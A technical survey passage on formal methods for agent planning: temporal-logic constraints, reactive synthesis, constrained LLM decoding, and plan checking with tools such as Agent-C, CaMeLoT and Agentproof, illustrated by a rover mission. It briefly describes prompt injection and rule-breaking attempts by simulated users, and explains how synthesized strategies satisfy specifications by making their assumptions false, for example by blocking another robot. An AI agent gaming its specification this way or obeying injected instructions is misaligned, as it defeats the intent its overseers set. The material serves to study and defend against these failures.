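- x ≥ 20 − M(1 − z₂)
- y ≤ 0 + M(1 − z₃)
- y ≥ 5 − M(1 − z₄)
- z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ ≥ 1

If z₁ is 1, the first line forces the rover to the left of the sand. If z₁ is 0, the line is always true, so it has no effect. The last line makes at least one of the four apply. A path with 60 time steps needs 240 such variables for this one patch of sand. Zhou and colleagues say the computation grows at most exponentially with the number of boundaries times the number of time steps. The constraints apply only at those steps, so Zhou and colleagues draw a margin around each obstacle to stop the vehicle from cutting a corner between steps.

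With this method, the planner can optimise fuel, time or robustness while satisfying the rules. If the vehicle's dynamics and the conditions are linear or convex, the solver can find the best plan overall, not just one that is better than similar plans. Zhou and colleagues chose this method over automata partly because their drone had to avoid moving aircraft, and the usual way of dividing a map into cells assumes that nothing on it moves.

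Run times vary widely. *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic* (Karaman and Frazzoli, 2008) planned a simulated military rescue with four vehicles. The rules covered which vehicle could attack which target and in what order, and no run took more than two seconds. The paper assumes that each proposition starts false and becomes true at most once. This assumption suits "target 1 has been visited" but not "the arm is stowed".

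In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) report that planning a 30-second flight for a small drone took 285.85 seconds. They reduced this to 40.67 seconds by splitting the formula into simpler parts, replacing φ U ψ with G φ ∧ F ψ. The new formula is stricter. For example, "stay out of zone 1 until you reach goal 1" becomes "stay out of zone 1 for the whole flight, and reach goal 1". Any plan that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the original, but the planner may miss a better plan or find none at all.

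Part of that saving may come from an error in the original formula. The operator's command was to stay out of the zone before reaching the goal, but ChatGPT-4o translated it with an extra "always" in front of the "until", which bans the zone again after each visit to the goal. In another scenario, an exact rewriting that split "always (φ and ψ)" into "always φ and always ψ" cut the average time over 100 runs from 54.4 to 23.9 seconds. The stricter versions were slightly slower, so a designer should try the exact rewriting first.

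A faster alternative replaces the minimum and maximum in the robustness formula with smooth approximations, so that a solver can follow gradients. Tumova and colleagues explain that the approximation never overstates robustness, so a positive result can be trusted. But the solver may stop at a plan that is only locally best, and it needs a good first guess, often one that already satisfies the formula. It may also fail to find a plan that obeys the constraints even when one exists.

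### Sampling possible motions

Robot arms and vehicles with complicated dynamics have too many possible positions to divide into cells. Sampling-based planners instead choose positions at random and connect those that the robot can move between, building a tree of possible motions. To add temporal rules, the planner labels each new point with its automaton state, in effect building the product one sample at a time, and stops when it reaches an accepting state.

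Sampling-based planners work without a complete map of cells. Many are probabilistically complete, meaning that if a plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches 100 percent as the number of samples grows. They cannot show that no plan exists, however long they run, so an unattended agent needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when time runs out. For endless missions, the planner also needs to build a graph instead of a tree, because a tree contains no cycles for the robot to repeat.

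### Constraining what a language model generates

An LLM agent writes its plan or next tool call as a series of tokens (short pieces of text), so it has no search tree to prune. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained generation changes these probabilities so that the model can write only permitted output. The method in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (2026) ensures that every partial output can still be extended to one that satisfies the specification.

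A plan's text must have the right format, and its actions must be possible in the order given. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a single automaton enforcing both requirements would have 350 million states on a typical household task and need 107 terabytes of memory. The method instead uses one automaton that reads tokens and another that reads whole actions, which together need 1.6 gigabytes. It also estimates how likely each token is to lead to a complete plan that obeys the constraints. Without this estimate, a model can choose a permitted token after which only implausible plans remain.

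On 100 household tasks, only 1 percent of the plans from the small model Llama 3.1 8B were executable, and it completed no tasks. With both automata, all of its plans were executable and it completed 47 percent of the tasks. With only the format constrained, it still completed none, so nearly all of the gain came from the rules about actions. But more than half of the executable plans still failed. Similarly, *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) enforces PDDL preconditions during generation, which guarantees only that the agent can carry out the plan. With only that guarantee, the rover's planner could still choose the route over the sand.

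### Agent-C

Many LLM agents can't write a full plan in advance, because each tool call depends on what the previous one returned. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which constrains such agents one tool call at a time. Developers write rules with operators such as "before" and "after", and the rules can refer to tools' inputs, their earlier outputs and the current contents of a database. For example, a rule can require that before an agent retrieves an order, it has successfully looked up the user who owns that order.

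For each call that the model proposes, Agent-C does the following:

1. It reads the tool's name and inputs from the generated text and fetches any database facts that the rules mention.
2. It adds the call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic.
3. It asks the solver Z3 whether some continuation of this trace satisfies the rules.
4. If so, the agent makes the call. If not, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.
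5. If the attempts run out, the agent receives an error message and makes no call.

The best version of step 4 needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It can then go back to the start of a faulty call and continue from there without processing the prompt again. Developers can do this with open-weight models they run themselves, but commercial providers don't expose these probabilities. For models such as GPT-5, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again and request a new call, which is similar to blocking calls at the tool interface. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) describes LTL-constrained agents that also reject and resample choices.

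In Kamath and colleagues' tests with the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, both versions obeyed every rule, but resending the prompt lowered the share of retail tasks completed from 42.1 to 36.5 percent and raised the output per call from 359 to 600 tokens. Checking also takes time. The larger Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds on an ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it.

The main tests used customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, including 34 in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break the rules. Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance, the share of tasks in which it followed the policy, from 83.7 to 100 percent. Kamath and colleagues report that utility rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Their separate results for ordinary tasks show a rise from 71.0 to 73.6 percent for the shop and from 38.0 to 42.8 percent for the airline. Weighted by the number of tasks, these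 results average to a rise from 61.0 to 64.3 percent, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Utility can rise under stricter control because, like the safe success rate, it counts only tasks in which the agent also follows the policy. An agent made to authenticate the user first may therefore complete a task that would otherwise have counted as a failure.

Like the solver that tested the rover's formulas, the check in step 3 has no mission model, so it can't determine whether a continuation is possible in practice. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C will let it open one even when the closing tool is broken. The agent can also stop before meeting such a requirement. Agent-C then marks the run as ending in an error, but it can't make the agent finish the task.

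## Planning when the environment can respond

The rover's rule-keeping plan assumes that every drive uses 15 units of battery. Suppose instead that a drive uses 20 units if the wheels slip and slow the rover down, and that the rover finds out whether they slip only by driving. The plan has the rover sample at C whatever happened on the way. With one slow drive, the rover ends with 30 units, the minimum the battery rule allows. With two it ends with 25, and with three it ends with 20, both of which break the rule.

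No other fixed sequence of actions solves this, because the right action at C depends on how much charge the rover has when it arrives. The rover needs a strategy, which gives an action for every situation that can arise. *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) makes the same point about robots that share a workspace with people. A robot with a fixed route would have to replan constantly, while a strategy computed in advance already contains a response to every change.

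### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis constructs such a strategy automatically from a specification. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) describes it for mobile robots as a game. At each step the environment makes a move, such as changing what the sensors detect, and then the robot makes its own. The robot wins if it satisfies the specification whatever moves the environment makes. A specification is realizable if the agent has a strategy that always wins. Treating loose ground as an opponent, though it has no intent to strand the rover, ensures that the strategy covers every case.

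Realizability is harder to achieve than satisfiability, which requires only one trace that meets the specification. In a simulation by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, a robot had to lead dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting places across 35 regions. The original rules required the robot to start herding a dog when it sensed one, unless it was already herding a cat, and to start herding a cat when it sensed one, unless it was already herding a mouse. It could never herd a dog and a cat together. A run in which a dog and a cat never appear together can satisfy all these rules, so the specification would have passed a satisfiability check. But the synthesis program produced no controller, because the environment could present both animals at once. The researchers fixed the rules by giving dogs priority.

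### Computing the winning region

The winning region is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy. For a mission that ends, a program can compute it backwards:

1. Start with the states in which the mission is complete and no rule is broken.
2. Add every state in which the agent has an action that breaks no rule and whose possible outcomes all lie in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to add.

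For the rover, this gives a minimum charge for each stage of the mission:

| Situation | Next action | Highest cost | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At R, sample sent | none | 0 | 30 |
| At R, carrying a sample | send | 10 | 40 |
| At C, carrying a sample, arm stowed | drive to R | 20 | 60 |
| At C, carrying a sample, arm out | stow the arm | 0 | 60 |
| At C, no sample yet, arm out | take a sample | 10 | 70 |
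| At C, no sample yet, arm stowed | extend the arm | 0 | 70 |
| At R, no sample yet | drive to C | 20 | 90 |
| At B, no sample yet | drive to R | 20 | 110 |

Sampling at C is therefore safe only with at least 70 units. The rover would need to start at B with 110 units but has only 100, so the mission is unrealizable. The environment wins by making both outward drives slow, so that the rover reaches C with 60 units.

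The four rules without the goal are realizable, since the rover can keep them by never taking a sample. A more useful strategy is to drive to C and sample only if at least 70 units are left. This keeps the rules in every case and completes the mission whenever both outward drives go normally. But a program that solves only the original game would not find this strategy, because it would report that the mission is unrealizable and stop.

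When there are only rules to keep and no goal to reach, the program starts with all states in which no rule is broken. It then repeatedly removes states from which the environment can force the run out of the set, whatever the agent does. Shields use regions like the resulting one to decide which actions to block.

### Assumptions and guarantees

If a mission is unrealizable only because of cases the designers consider impossible, they can exclude those cases with an assumption. The specification then has the form "assumptions → guarantees", and the agent must satisfy the guarantees only if the assumptions hold.

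Suppose the designers have surveyed the ground and assume that at most one drive will be slow. The program must also track whether the slow drive has happened. If it hasn't, the rover still needs 70 units to sample, and it arrives at C with exactly 70. If it has, the return drive will use 15 units, so the rover needs only 65, and it arrives with exactly 65. The mission is now realizable, with 30 units left in the worst case.

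The fixed plan would also work under this assumption, because it excludes every case where the rover needed to react. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies. For example, a rover that samples with 65 units and then has a second slow drive ends with 25. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also make strong assumptions, including that the sensors are always right. If someone carries their robot somewhere else, the controller will most likely have no valid next move and will halt.

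### GR(1), a fragment that computers can handle

Deciding whether an LTL specification is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, recall that this result discouraged many practitioners from trying synthesis on systems of any size. They show how to solve a restricted class much faster. It is called generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), and its central formula is:

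(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

The environment must bring about each condition p again and again, and the agent must do the same for each condition q. The specification can also fix the starting state and restrict the individual steps of both sides.

The rover's rules fit this form. The arm, sand and battery rules restrict individual steps. The sending rule becomes G F ¬unsent, using the same "unsent" fact as the PDDL version. GR(1) cannot express F G φ, which requires φ to become true at some unspecified time and then stay true forever. Kress-Gazit and colleagues found they could still express most of the robot tasks they encountered.

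In GR(1) the environment moves first at each step, so the model should reveal how long a drive takes only in the step after the rover sets off. Otherwise the modeled rover could see in advance that a drive would be slow and decline to make it, which the real rover can't do.

For a game with N states, the algorithm needs on the order of m × n × N² operations on sets of states, but N can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. In 2009, Kress-Gazit and colleagues took a few seconds to compute a controller with a few hundred states and about an hour for one with 50,000. In 2015, Ehlers and colleagues solved a maze game with 2²¹ positions, about two million, in 28 seconds on a laptop processor. They used binary decision diagrams, which store large sets of states compactly, so they didn't have to list the positions one by one.

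These games must have a finite number of states, so the rover's battery charge is modeled in discrete levels. *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, by Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, extends the approach to programs that work with integers or real numbers.

### Satisfying a specification by making its assumptions false

An "if-then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an agent can satisfy "assumptions → guarantees" by making an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and who can then keep the promise by injuring a player.

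Suppose the rover has a fast gear that always makes the wheels slip, so every drive in this gear is slow and uses 20 units. The designers still assume that at most one drive will be slow. If the rover drives from B to R and back in fast gear, it makes two slow drives, so the assumption is false and the specification requires nothing more. The rover can then sit at B forever or drive over the sand with its arm out. Making the assumption false takes two actions, while the real mission takes seven, so a program that looks for the quickest way to satisfy the specification will prefer it.

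Synthesis tools have produced strategies that satisfy a specification by making its assumptions about the environment false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) give an example in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*. A robot must keep visiting two opposite corners of a six-cell maze, which it shares with a moving obstacle that is really a second robot. The specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two corners, so the obstacle must eventually clear the passage in the middle. The tool slugs returned a strategy in which the robot parks forever in the passage or in one of the obstacle's corners. This prevents the obstacle from continuing to visit both of its corners, which makes the assumption false, so the robot satisfies the specification even though it stops visiting its own corners.

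The fault lies in how the algorithm treats waiting. According to Ehlers and colleagues, each move in a GR(1) strategy reaches the current goal, gets closer to it, or waits for the environment to behave as assumed. The algorithm doesn't distinguish waiting for a door to open from standing where the door can't open. It also counts any state in which the environment has no permitted move as a win for the agent. The rover reaches such a state when it chooses the fast gear a second time, because the drive must be slow and the assumption rules out another slow drive.

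GR(1) tools normally apply a stricter version of "if-then", in which the agent must not break a safety guarantee before the environment has broken a safety assumption. This stops the rover from crossing the sand first and making the assumption false later. It doesn't stop the two fast drives, which break no rule. It also doesn't protect guarantees about what must eventually happen. Bloem and colleagues describe a system that must eventually grant every request, on the assumption that requests keep coming but nobody repeats one before it is granted. The system can make this assumption false by never granting anything, which prevents further requests.

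### Rewriting the assumptions

A specification is well-separated if the agent cannot force the environment to violate the assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that they were often not well-separated. Their tool finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem.

Ehlers and Raman describe a test in which the designer adds a guarantee that nothing can satisfy, G F false, and runs the synthesis program again. Any state that still wins does so only because the agent can make an assumption false. The rover's specification fails this test because the two fast drives still win.

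The rover's designers can fix this by assuming that at most one drive *in normal gear* is slow. The rover can't influence whether this assumption holds, so it can no longer avoid its requirements by making the assumption false. It also has to avoid the fast gear on the way out, because it would otherwise reach C with too little charge to be sure of getting the sample back.

Such repairs do not increase the run time of the final synthesis, but people have to find and write them. Ehlers and colleagues consider this impractical in general because the exceptions can be numerous and hard to find.

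Another test swaps the roles and checks whether the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the agent does. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) likewise requires that the system cannot trivially make an assumption false. But Bloem and colleagues call the role-swapping test rather strong. It would reject the assumption in the six-cell maze because the robot can always block the passage, even though the assumption is reasonable if the robot cooperates.

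### Changing the algorithm

The alternative is to keep the assumptions and exclude strategies that exploit them. Majumdar and colleagues require a strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that the environment can still meet its liveness assumptions from every point of a run. No extra LTL formula can express this requirement, because it concerns what remains possible, so their algorithm builds it into the computation of the winning region.

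The theoretical worst case stays the same, but the strategies take longer to compute and are much larger:

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard GR(1) | Non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

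In all four mazes, the robot blocked the obstacle when it followed the standard strategy. That strategy has few states partly because blocking the obstacle is simpler than carrying out the real mission. When Majumdar and colleagues prevented blocking by letting the obstacle jump over the robot, the standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting strategy.

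Non-conflicting strategies also rely on a flexible environment. The obstacle may have only one way left to reach its corner and be unable to take it for a reason the model omits, such as having to go back and recharge first. The robot would then block the obstacle after all.

The method of Ehlers and colleagues requires the agent to always leave a way for all assumptions and guarantees to hold. It also deletes every move that would give the environment no permitted move, which rules out the rover's second fast drive. On their large maze, it raised computing time from 28 to 464 seconds and memory use from 205 to 590 megabytes. Some specifications have an ordinary winning strategy but no cooperative one, for example when the environment can get itself stuck.

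*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) likewise presents a way to synthesise controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption. It also gives faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

None of these algorithms corrects a badly worded assumption. Under the original assumption, a cooperative rover may still make one fast drive. It would then plan on all its other drives being normal, because the one slow drive has already happened. But the rover caused that slow drive itself, and the ground may still be loose further on. Rewriting the assumption is therefore better in the rover example.

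If the same team controls both agents, such as two rovers on a joint mission, a program can synthesise both strategies together. Bloem and colleagues point out that each strategy may then work only with that exact partner, so a software update to one rover could invalidate the other's guarantee. Assume-guarantee synthesis is a compromise that requires each agent's strategy to work with any partner that meets its own specification. The team can then replace one strategy later, but sometimes no such pair exists even though a fully coordinated pair does.

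### When the probabilities are known

A worst-case game treats a slow drive the same way whether it happens half the time or once in a thousand drives. If designers know the probabilities, they can use a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to its possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. The planner then looks for the strategy most likely to satisfy the specification. Tumova and colleagues note that this generally requires a deterministic automaton for the formula, and that the problem is especially hard to solve computationally when the agent can only partly observe its own state.

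Suppose each of the rover's drives has an independent 10 percent chance of being slow. The result depends on how much charge the rover requires before it samples at C:

| Charge required at C | Mission complete, rules kept | A rule broken | No sample, rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 units | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| 65 units | 97.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| none (the fixed plan) | 97.2% | 2.8% | 0% |

Requiring 65 units is better than following the fixed plan because it breaks fewer rules and completes just as many missions. A rover that reaches C with 60 units can't succeed anyway.

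Requiring 65 units also helps if loose ground slows all three drives, because the rover then reaches C with 60 units, takes no sample and violates no constraint.

A probability bound means only that violations will be rare over many missions, if the model's probabilities are right. Even at a risk of 1.8 percent per mission, the chance of at least one violation in 50 independent missions is about 60 percent. The strategy with the highest probability of success may also fail in the worst case, even when another strategy would be certain to succeed.

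Bloem and colleagues suggest using probabilities to choose between several winning options, or to do as well as possible in states where no strategy is certain to win. The rover can take its sample with a guarantee of not breaking a rule if it has 70 units at C, but with 65, sampling carries a 10 percent risk of breaking one. The people responsible have to decide before the mission whether a sample is worth that risk.

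## Checking plans and planning programs before the run

A planner that builds the rules into its search returns only plans that satisfy them, if the planner has no bugs. Many agents don't have such a planner. Some use a planner that accepts only a goal, and others use a language model, which can write a plan that breaks a rule in its own prompt. In these cases, a separate program can check each plan before the agent starts. Developers can also check the program that chooses the plans, which covers plans it hasn't produced yet.

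Even well-tested planners make mistakes. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) compares a leading planner with a planning method proved correct and finds that the leading planner sometimes wrongly reports that no plan of a certain length exists.

### Checking a single plan

A plan validator determines whether a plan solves a given planning problem. It goes through the actions in order, checks each one's preconditions and applies its effects. It then evaluates the goal and any constraints on the resulting trace. Because the validator doesn't search, the amount of work it does depends mainly on the length of the plan, not on the number of states in the model.

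Suppose a language model proposes that the rover drive to R and then C, extend its arm, take a sample, drive back to R and send. Every precondition holds, the rover finishes with 35 units of battery and the sample reaches Earth. A validator that checks only the goal accepts this plan. If it also evaluates G (drive → stowed), it reports a violation at position 5, where the rover drives back with its arm still extended.

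Validators are easier to trust than planners because they are much simpler, as *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) argues. Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL, an ordinary C++ program. The paper goes further by defining the meaning of PDDL's temporal features in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and proving that its own validator follows that definition. An exact definition matters because people have interpreted parts of PDDL differently.

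Even a validator proven correct can't detect errors in the mission model, because it uses the same model as the planner. It also can't detect when a planner wrongly reports that no plan exists, because there is no plan to check.

### Plans with flexible timing

One simulation is enough to check a plan if the plan and the model determine everything that happens. But timeline planners often leave times open so that the agent can adjust them during the run. Orlandini, Cesta and Fratini (2011) explain in *TGA-Based Controllers for Flexible Plan Execution* that such a flexible plan represents a range of possible schedules. The agent chooses some of the times, such as when to start a transmission, and the environment determines others, such as how long a drive takes.

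In the rover's timeline model, which uses Umbrico's durations, the orbiter stays in view for 60 to 100 time units and then out of view for 1 to 100. If it comes into view just as the rover leaves B, it next comes into view 61 to 200 units later. The rover needs 70 to 135 units to collect its sample and get back to R.

A plan to start sending at time 100 passes a simulation in which the rover is back at 91 and the orbiter returns at 100, but the plan fails if the orbiter returns at 150. No other fixed time is safe either, because the orbiter could be out of view at any moment from time 60 onwards.

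The rover can still guarantee that it sends its data if it reacts to events. Once back at R, it can wait until the orbiter next appears, then start sending immediately. The transmission takes at most 32 units and the orbiter stays for at least 60, so this works whatever the environment does. A flexible plan is called dynamically controllable if it has a strategy that always works and chooses the time of each action using only what has already happened. *Planning and Execution with Flexible Timelines* credits the basic definitions to Vidal and Fargier.

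A small extra rule can make the plan uncontrollable. Suppose the rover must finish sending within 100 time units of finishing a sample. The orbiter may disappear while the rover is still sampling and stay away for 100 units, and the transmission may then take another 32. No strategy can guarantee that the rover meets the deadline, although many individual schedules do meet it.

Checking for dynamic controllability means solving a game against the environment, as in reactive synthesis, but with clocks. Cialdea Mayer and Orlandini, in *An executable semantics of flexible plans in terms of timed game automata*, translate the plan into finite machines with clocks, in which the agent controls some transitions and the environment controls the others. The model checker UPPAAL-TIGA then determines whether the agent can always complete the plan, and may also produce a strategy for doing so. Cesta,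 Finzi and colleagues found that such checks are fast enough to run before execution. Orlandini and colleagues report that computing the strategy is also fast enough to use with a planner that plans only a short way ahead.

### Plans in plain language

Language models often write plans in English, which a validator can't read. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had a language model translate each planning problem and its plan into a state graph for the model checker NuSMV. Facts became true-or-false variables, preconditions became conditions on changing them, and a variable called "stage" kept the actions in order. The language model also wrote the goal as an LTL formula of the form F goal. For comparison, the same models judged the plans directly, without NuSMV:

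| Method | Accuracy | F1 score | No usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 95.9% | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 52.1% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o alone | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0% |

The F1 score combines the share of accepted plans that were valid with the share of valid plans that the method accepted. Accuracy and F1 both leave out cases with no usable result. If those cases counted as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV would be about 89 percent.

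The formal check therefore made both models less accurate. Ramani and colleagues value it because it provides a guarantee that direct judgements lack, but that guarantee applies only to the state graph, which the language model wrote. They found that some of GPT-5's graphs passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. If a tested mission model already exists, it is safer to have the language model write only the list of actions and check that list with a validator.

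### Plans written as code

If the plan is a program, software can build the state graph without a language model. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, uses such plans to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. One language model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, based only on the user's request. Another model, with no access to tools, extracts data from untrusted text. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call as it happens.

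Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before the first tool call:

1. A program turns the plan into a finite state machine. An "if" becomes two branches, and a loop may repeat any number of times.
2. It labels each state with the tool being called, the tools already called, and whether each input may come from an untrusted source.
3. The model checker nuXmv tests the state machine against rules in CTL.
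4. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT describes the violating path in English, and the language model revises the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or the attempts run out.

One rule, for an agent that handles security alerts, is that it must resolve every ticket it creates or escalate it to a response team:

AG (create → AF (resolve ∨ escalate))

In CTL, AG means "in every state of every possible future", and AF means "at some point in every possible future". CaMeL's own checks can't naturally express this rule because each check covers only one call.

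Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for this agent and seven faulty versions of an eight-step plan, each breaking one rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The team chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this test shows that the checker works but not how often it would help in practice.

They also compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In 22 tasks, the plans didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL uses facts known only during the run, such as who can read a shared file. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies, so it still needs CaMeL's checks during the run.

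CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model fills in templates such as "A is required before B", and a program translates them into CTL. The language model identified exactly the right state-changing tools in 85 of the 97 tasks.

These derived rules can be weaker than the request. In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looks suspicious. The resulting rule, AG (check → EF update), requires only that a password change remain possible after the check. CaMeLoT's state machine leaves out the conditions of "if" statements, so a plan that changes the password only when nothing is suspicious would also pass.

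CaMeLoT doesn't model what tools return, either. One of the seven rules requires human approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network, but the formula checks only that the plan has called the tool that requests approval. The example of a safe plan requests approval and isolates the computer in the next step, without using the reply. If approval were refused, the agent would still isolate the computer unless the tool itself stopped the program.

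### Fixed workflows

Many developers fix the order of an agent's steps in advance, as a graph, and have the language model carry out individual steps and choose between branches. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts these graphs automatically from four common frameworks and checks them for structural faults, such as a step with no way forward. It also combines the graph with an automaton for each temporal rule and searches the product for a violation, much as a planner searches for a plan.

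In one workflow, an agent sorts emails and drafts replies, but the developer forgot to connect the step that drafts normal-priority replies to the sending step. The tool reports the path to this dead end. A test would find the fault only if it included a normal-priority email.

Of 18 workflows, 5 had structural faults and 10 had no human approval step. These figures don't show how common such faults are, because Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves and included typical mistakes on purpose. They also consider some of the ten harmless enough not to need approval.

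The basic approval check accepts any workflow that has a human step, even on a branch unrelated to the risky action. An optional, stricter version requires every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human step, which is closer to what most people would mean by the rule. For workflows built with LangGraph, the checker identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it can miss one called "manager review".

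One of their temporal rules has its order reversed. It is meant to require approval for deploying software, but it is written as "deploy → F approve", which requires approval after the deployment. The past-time formula G (deploy → O approve) would require it beforehand.

Neither CaMeLoT nor Agentproof checks what the language model writes within a step, so a workflow can contain every required review and still send the customer a wrong answer. Dantas and colleagues searched the literature in May 2026 and found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an LLM agent's whole task.

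### Checking the program that makes the decisions

Checks on individual plans have to run again each time the agent replans. Checking the decision-making program once can cover all its future decisions, but the program has to be explicit enough to analyse. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents have programs of this kind, which store beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the goals the agent is currently pursuing. Written rules determine what the agent does given its beliefs and goals.

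Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check whether such an agent ever makes a wrong choice given its beliefs. With A for "the agent has just done" and B for "the agent believes", the rover's arm rule would become:

G (A drive → B stowed)

The model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's program with every combination of sensor inputs the program could receive. This avoids having to model the terrain or the weather. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that AJPF checks the same code the agent will use in operation, and does so in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down. But checking real code typically takes much longer than checking a simplified model.

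In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person buried after an earthquake. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that it actually finds the person, they had to also assume that its sensors are right, its motors work correctly and the person doesn't move. Stating these assumptions separately lets people judge whether they are realistic.

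The proof about beliefs holds even when the beliefs are false, as with the stuck arm switch, so other parts of the agent need separate checks. Cardoso and colleagues checked their simulated Curiosity rover's decisions with AJPF, its interpretation of sensor data with the program verifier Dafny, and its messages to the wheels, arm and mast with the model checker FDR4.

Dennis and colleagues also show how to check a team one agent at a time. They prove that a searching robot will report any person it finds, and that a lifting robot will come to believe it has freed the person if it receives such a report. If messages always arrive, the two results together cover the whole rescue, without the model checker having to explore both robots at once.

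### The Remote Agent

A fault in the software that carries out an agent's plans can stop a mission even when the plan is correct. This happened to the Remote Agent, which controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft for a trial in May 1999. The agent had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a component that diagnosed faults.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how a NASA team checked part of the executive with the model checker Spin in 1997. This part kept tasks from interfering with each other, for example when one wanted a camera on and another wanted it off. The team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a model of 500 lines and checked two rules:

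- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a condition that tasks rely on fails, those tasks stop.

They found five errors. One broke the first rule, three broke the second, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice. The four serious ones occurred when concurrent tasks interrupted each other at an unlucky moment.

The Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft on 17 May 1999. The next morning, with 70 percent of its objectives complete, the executive stopped responding. Two of its tasks had become stuck in the following way:

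1. The first task checked whether a new signal had arrived, and none had.
2. Before it began to wait, the second task sent the signal.
3. The first task then began waiting for a signal that had already come.
4. The second task waited for a reply that the first would never send.

One of the errors from 1997 had this same pattern, and the team had suggested fixing it by preventing any interruption between the check and the wait. But the fault in flight was in a different part of the executive, which programmers had written after the 1997 verification. More than 300 hours of system tests had not triggered it.

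After the failure, the same group tried to find the fault without help from the people who had debugged it. They knew only that it involved communication between a planning process and an executive process. Some read the code and noticed a suspicious section that resembled the 1997 error. Others modelled that section over a weekend, and the model checker found the deadlock. The experiment shows that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but it is weaker evidence that one would have found the fault in the full program.

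### How far model checking scales

Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, so tests can easily miss one that causes a deadlock. A model checker can cover all of them by examining each combination of positions once. Each task has 11 possible positions, counting the start, so there are only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. But ten such tasks have about 26 billion combinations, and this growth is known as state explosion.

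The 1997 models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, which Spin could search in 20 seconds or less. Making them that small took about 12 person-weeks, and nobody proved that the simplifications preserved every error. Simplifying can also create false alarms. In the model made after the flight, the counter for new signals returned to zero after two, so three signals in a row looked the same as none. Havelund and colleagues later built a tool that replaces such counters with yes-or-no facts, such as "the counter has not changed", and uses a theorem prover to check that the replacement is sound.

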